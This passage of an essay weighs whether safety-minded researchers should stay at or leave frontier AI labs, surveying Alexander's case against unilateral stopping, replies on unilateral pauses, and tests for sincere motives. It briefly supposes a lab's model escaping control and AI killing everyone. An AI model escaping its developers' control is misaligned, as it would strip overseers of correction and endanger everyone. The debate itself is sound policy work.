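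Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (research on making AI systems do what people intend), replied the next day, "Jacob is correct here". He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

Hubinger stayed, but he doesn't say why in the posts that Stanciuc quotes. Stanciuc supplies a reason that she thinks everyone involved shares, which is that stopping "hands the frontier to whoever is least worried about it".

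Coxon and Hubinger could agree about the danger and still both be right about what to do, because they had different jobs. A less careful person in Coxon's job might well produce much the same model. Hubinger's job depends mostly on care, so a careless replacement could do a lot of damage. His work may also help the lab sell its models, as with the safety researcher in the reckless release, which he would have to weigh too.

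If Hubinger's presence lowers the risk from 10% to 9.999%, he saves 80,000 lives in expectation, and if it raises the risk to 10.001%, 80,000 more people die in expectation. Stakes this high give him a strong reason to find out whether he raises or lowers the risk, but they don't determine whether he should stay.

### Rules that hold whatever the result

Some critics think such calculations are irrelevant. Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, has discussed whether people who support AI companies break a "deontological bar", a rule that people must not break even when doing so would lead to better results. He imagined one company whose product has a 90% chance of ending in catastrophe and another whose product has an 80% chance. Helping the second company win would reduce the risk, but it also seems like endorsing something evil. He mentioned a Twitter poll on whether people would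 become a concentration camp guard if they expected to be only 90% as brutal as the average guard.

Alexander noted that people who work with the labs have a similar worry, suspecting that some kinds of activism are morally forbidden whatever good they might achieve. A mass movement against AI needs allies, and its organisers have limited control over who joins and what they do.

A bar needs a clear description of what it forbids. "Never work for an AI company" is too broad, since it would cover a firm that only sorts photographs. A more plausible rule is never to help build something that you believe has a real chance of killing everyone. That rule would seem to forbid capabilities research by anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate, but not by someone who puts the risk near zero. A critic who accuses the second person of breaking the rule is disagreeing with their estimate.

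The rule may also have exceptions. A surgeon may perform an operation that could kill a patient who will probably die without it, and a lab that expects its rivals to build dangerous AI anyway can claim to be in the same position. But surgeons need the patient's consent, and nobody has given a lab consent on behalf of everyone alive. The comparison with murder also counts against the lab's argument. If several people are planning to kill Bob, it is still wrong for me to try to kill him first, even if I'm a worse shot and he might survive.

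If a moral rule forbids building such a thing, it doesn't matter how bad the replacement would be, just as it doesn't matter how brutal the reserve guard would be. But the guard's case is easier to judge than the lab's, because the camp exists to do harm. A lab creates a risk of catastrophe but also offers large benefits, and most moral rules against imposing risks allow some weighing of risks against benefits. Someone who isn't convinced that the rule exists, or that it covers this case, has to compare what happens if careful people stay with what happens if they leave.

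### The case against stopping alone

Alexander made that comparison in "Against SURA", an essay of autumn 2026. SURA is his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, quotes his definition, which covers companies, employees and countries. In each case it concerns those who take the alignment problem seriously:

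- Such companies must stop even if they expect the race to continue without them.
- Such employees should quit, whether they work on capabilities or alignment, and even if they think their company is morally better than its competitors.
- Such countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress even if they expect others to carry on.

Alexander describes people who hold this view as having "no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". He supports a global pause himself, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is his name for everything else, in which the race continues and the careful companies try to handle it well. Mowshowitz, in a summary that he meant to be fair to Alexander, reports an argument with roughly these steps:

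1. Plan A is the best plan, but it probably won't happen.
2. A large share of the good outcomes therefore come from Plan C.
3. Plan C works better when the people inside AI companies take alignment seriously.
4. SURA removes those people from the companies, and those companies from the race.
5. SURA therefore ruins Plan C for the sake of a better chance at Plan A.
6. SURA is bad even for Plan A.

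Alexander concludes that people should work for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. On his view, SURA makes sense only if one accepts some combination of four further claims: that alignment is nearly hopeless under Plan C, that racing violates a deontological bar, that racing uses up valuable time, and that people who quit help bring about a pause.

A calculation with invented numbers shows what the argument depends on. Suppose Plan A has a 20% chance of happening. Things go well 90% of the time under Plan A and 60% of the time under Plan C. The overall chance of a good outcome is

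0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.66

Plan C accounts for 0.48 of that 0.66, or nearly three-quarters. Suppose a wave of resignations raises the chance of Plan A to 25% but makes Plan C less likely to go well.

| Plan C goes well, without resignations | Plan C goes well, with resignations | Good outcome overall, without | Good outcome overall, with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50% | 66% | 60% |
| 60% | 59% | 66% | 66.8% |
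| 20% | 16.7% | 34% | 35% |

In the first row Alexander is right, and the resignations do more harm than good. In the second, they lower Plan C's chance of success by only one percentage point and do slightly more good than harm. In the third, they reduce that chance by the same proportion as in the first, but the loss is smaller because Plan C usually fails anyway. If Alexander is also right that SURA makes Plan A less likely, the resignations do more harm than good in every row.

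Mowshowitz agrees that Plan A may well fail and calls this Alexander's strongest point. He also accepts that SURA would hurt Plan C if everybody followed it fully. But a researcher who resigns isn't deciding for everybody, and Mowshowitz expects, though he isn't sure, that reasonable versions of SURA at the present scale help even Plan C. He thinks people who quit major labs while raising the alarm obviously do some good. He adds that the world can prepare for both plans without every person or group working on both.

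He is less sure about alignment. He respects people who think it is nearly hopeless under Plan C, but they haven't fully convinced him. He also says that Alexander's four claims aren't the only reasons for SURA, so refuting all four wouldn't refute SURA. That is fair, but anyone who relies on another reason has to say what it is.

Nicholas Decker, an economics blogger, took Alexander's side in *Three Points About AI Safety* (2026). The post opens with a notice that Mechanize, Inc. sponsored it and is hiring software engineers. Decker promises that his views are entirely independent of the sponsorship. His main argument is that safety takes money and time. A company that delays a risky model, or spends more on monitoring it, needs a lead over its competitors to do this. If the leading companies paused now, the others would catch up, and everyone would take more risks.

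Decker also argues that AI has no realistic way to kill everyone for at least three years, partly because there aren't enough robots to keep an AI running without people. He thinks a pause now would waste a lead that careful companies will need later. This supports Alexander's conclusion, but it makes Decker a poor match for George, because someone who sees so little danger in the present work has little to justify. His argument is most useful to someone who thinks the danger is real but still some years away, and that the lead will last until then.

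### A pause with a way back

Geoffrey Irving, an AI safety researcher, thinks Alexander attacked a weak version of the idea. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a better one, in which a frontier lab announces that it has stopped its frontier training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research as well. The lab moves the staff to alignment and products instead of dismissing them, and resumes training if other companies don't pause in response. According to Irving, Alexander admits deep in his essay that he isn't arguing against pauses like this.

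Irving's version removes the fourth step of Alexander's argument. The careful people stay in the company, and the company stays in the race unless its example works. Irving's version also makes the pause easier to organise, because the company can define the pause by its own teams and projects without first agreeing on a definition with its rivals.

Irving doubts that it would be easier to get a company to promise instead to pause if the others do, though such a promise sounds safer. To keep it, managers would have to act on ambiguous evidence about what their rivals were doing and why, which he says companies tend not to do. In the model of five labs with different thresholds for stopping, nobody could tell from outside whether one lab stopping would lead the others to stop. A lab can find out by pausing for a limited time, and if it guesses wrong, it loses only the time it paused.

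Suppose a careful lab is three months ahead of its nearest rival, and both move at the same speed. If the careful lab alone pauses completely for six weeks, it is still six weeks ahead when it resumes, and the most advanced AI in the world is six weeks behind where it would have been. If it never resumes, the rival catches up after three months. The pause has then delayed the frontier by three months, but a less careful lab takes the lead. A unilateral pause shorter than the lead therefore avoids the result that Alexander and Decker fear.

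Anthropic's delay in training its next model is a step in this direction. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that the delay's main purpose was to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), and that no incident prompted it. He calls six weeks very substantial in a race where American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is much narrower than Irving's pause, since other capabilities research can continue, but it shows that a company can give up time without waiting for its rivals to do the same.

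### If every lab reasons this way

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to Plan C, the plan that Alexander wants to protect. His *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) breaks the plan into steps. The careful companies race to widen their lead. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause. They then put all their effort into making one AI safe, and release it just before the less careful companies catch up.

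Buterin accepts that this makes sense to the people inside those companies, but he objects that it would make just as much sense to anyone who thought they were on the good side. He thinks people should treat others in ways that would make the world better if everyone did the same, and says he learned this partly from Alexander's own essays of the 2010s. In one of them, Alexander preferred logical debate to violence because debate favours people who are right, while violence works equally well for anyone. Building the most powerful AI first is more like violence in this respect, so Buterin sees little practical difference between Plan C and the openly nationalist argument that America must dominate AI, although he finds Alexander's tone far more considerate.

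Suppose we ranked five labs from most to least careful. Every lab except the last could truthfully say that a less careful lab is in the race. The claim is therefore nearly always true, and four labs could each use it as a reason to speed up. A lab needs to know who would lead if it stopped, and whether that lab would be worse.

Buterin's rule doesn't settle what to do once others have broken it. In a reply that Pace (2026) quotes in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander says that he wants a mutual pause first, and failing that, a pause among the most careful companies. But if an attempt at a bargain fails, he doesn't think the better side should surrender. He offers four comparisons:

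- He thinks both American parties are bad, but he supports the Democrats as the lesser evil and wouldn't ask their candidates to drop out.
- He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask good people to desert the Ukrainian army.
- He would like a world without nuclear weapons, but he wouldn't ask one country to give up its own while its enemies kept theirs.
- He hates Twitter, but he stays so that bad people don't dominate it.

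Ben Pace, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, answers with three comparisons. In the first, drug cartels in Mexico are arming themselves to overthrow the government. A group of citizens also takes up arms, planning to overthrow the government first, arrest the cartels and restore democracy. Pace asks whether the government, if it defeats the cartels, should reward these citizens or arrest them too. In the second, a new social media site is so addictive that people are dying, and a rival company builds an equally deadly one, promising to fix it once everybody has joined. In the third, an employee's AI safety company decides to build a doomsday device because its people are more upstanding than those at the company already building one.

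The two sets of comparisons differ in where the danger comes from. Voting for the Democrats doesn't make a Republican victory more harmful, and the existence of Ukraine's army doesn't put the world at risk. In Pace's examples, the better side is building the same dangerous thing as the worse side, which fits AI more closely if a careful lab's model could also escape control. Nuclear weapons are the hardest case for Pace, because they too could kill enormous numbers of people whoever owns them. But a country can keep them for decades as a deterrent without firing one, whereas under Plan C the careful companies mean to release what they build.

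Alexander's comparisons also fit better because Pace's Mexican example includes a government that can arrest both groups and has already dealt with the first. A researcher at a frontier lab has no such power over the other labs. Pace's example is about how a government should treat a reckless group with good intentions, and "arrest them too" seems right. It is less obvious what a member of the second group should do while the cartels are still arming and no government can act.

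### The facts in dispute

Much of this disagreement is about three factual questions: whether departures influence others, whether a careful lab changes how its rivals behave, and whether staying speeds up the race.

Coxon's resignation is the best recent evidence about departures. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026), and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. On 9 September Senator Bernie Sanders also agreed, and said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and the biggest labs endorsed a slower pace within hours.

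We know the order of these events but not what caused them. In July, more than a thousand lab employees had already signed *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked for help with slowing down and now has 1,386 signatures. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down, the faster progress since the summer and the OpenAI break-in, and both predated Coxon's posts. Sanders had called for AI regulation before. As Alexander (2026) argues in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, the heads of AI companies were giving the same warnings before they had companies, although the warnings had recently become more dire.

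Coxon may still have affected the timing, or made it easier for others to speak. Well-known employees had left Anthropic and OpenAI over safety in earlier years, but the heads of the labs didn't respond by asking for a slowdown. This suggests that a resignation has much more effect when many people are already worried. Coxon's case is strong evidence that a departure can reach a huge audience, but only weak evidence that it can change what companies do.

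A departing researcher's testimony is harder to replace than their work, because the public knows they gave up a job to speak. They can also do useful work after leaving. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, whose forecasts now figure in the debate over Amodei's proposals. So a researcher should compare staying with the best thing they could do outside the lab, not with leaving quietly.

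There is some evidence that careful labs improve their rivals' conduct. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, is mostly critical of the company but thinks it has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Plan C also requires the careful companies to have enough of a lead to stop and finish the safety work. CA23 expects Anthropic to have less than a month's lead when it needs one. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Even if every American company joined the pause and their lead was a full year, they would have only the minimum of the "year or two" that Amodei hoped could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which is more than a lead of this size would allow.

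The two sides also disagree about how much competitors depend on the leaders. Decker assumes that trailing companies would keep advancing if the leaders paused. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that a slowdown in America would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have worse methods to steal and weaker American models to use for distillation, which means training one model on the answers of another.

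Both could be right, because followers can close the gap quickly while they have someone to copy, then slow down once they have to find their own way. In that case, a careful lab that races to stay ahead of its competitors also speeds them up, and the careful researcher has to subtract this from whatever good they do. Nobody knows how large the effect is, but it is likely to be larger for someone who invents new training methods than for someone who tests finished models.

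### Telling a sincere reason from a convenient one

A researcher can believe that their replacement would be worse, enjoy the salary, and not know which keeps them in the job. George has the same problem, since his family needs the money. As Gardner said of the arms dealer, a competitor's worse conduct can justify someone's actions only if they acted partly to prevent it. There are some ways for a researcher to check whether this is part of their reason for staying.

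Someone who stays for this reason should first ask whether the replacement really would be worse. People tend to compare themselves with the most reckless person they can imagine in the field, when they should compare themselves with the candidate their manager would probably hire. That candidate may be just as worried about AI. In a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, over half of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences thought there was at least a 10% chance of AI causing human extinction or something similarly bad. Worried researchers aren't necessarily careful, and a lab may attract people who worry less than average. Still, Ines can't simply assume that her replacement would be careless.

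The argument is also stronger for a group than for one person. If all the careful employees left at once, the lab might have trouble finding enough equally careful replacements, whereas it would need only one if Ines left alone.

Next, we can ask what harm the person has prevented. By the earlier estimate, a year of ordinary capabilities research causes about 2,000 deaths in expectation. Ines would offset that if her care lowered the risk of catastrophe by 1 in 4 million a year. Nobody can measure so small a change, so she can always believe she has achieved it. Specific events are better evidence, such as a release that managers delayed because she objected, or a faulty training environment she found before anyone used it.

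She should then ask whether a colleague would have made the same objection a day later. Someone who calls their capabilities research replaceable, but takes full credit for every warning, is using two standards. The difference may be justified if, say, hundreds of people at the lab can improve a training method but only two are willing to tell its chief executive that a launch is unsafe. She would have to check whether that is true of the lab.

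Her attitude to a joint stop is also evidence of whether this is her real reason for staying. If she stays only because others would carry on, she should want them to stop and be willing to do something about it. *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, an online post, describes people who want the status of building superintelligence first and persuade themselves that they must do it because they are the safest. When asked to support a joint stop, even by signing a statement, they find some reason not to. The post also suggests that their reluctance spreads to sincere colleagues in their social circles. Refusing to sign one statement is weak evidence against her, since she may object to the wording, but she is harder to believe if she has objected to every proposal so far.

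The last question is when they would leave. Amodei's promise that Anthropic would stop if it came to think safe AI impossible is a real condition, but it's hard to see what would trigger it. Hubinger's admission that the company has no plan for superintelligence didn't, because safe AI could be possible even if nobody knows how to build it. Decker argues that nobody will ever know for certain that they have solved alignment, so a pause until then would never end. A company could likewise keep working indefinitely, because it may never know for certain that alignment is impossible.

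If careful people stay in the job because a careless replacement would do more damage, then more danger makes it more important that they stay. The danger could rise from 10% to 50% and they would still have no reason to leave, so "I would leave if it became too dangerous" is inconsistent with their reason for staying. They stay because they can change what the lab does, so they should instead plan to leave once they no longer can, or once they could do more good outside.

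It helps to decide early what would make you resign, and to tell somebody. Suppose Ines writes to a friend in January that she will resign if managers overrule her safety objections on two releases in a row. She will then find it harder to raise the number to three in December.
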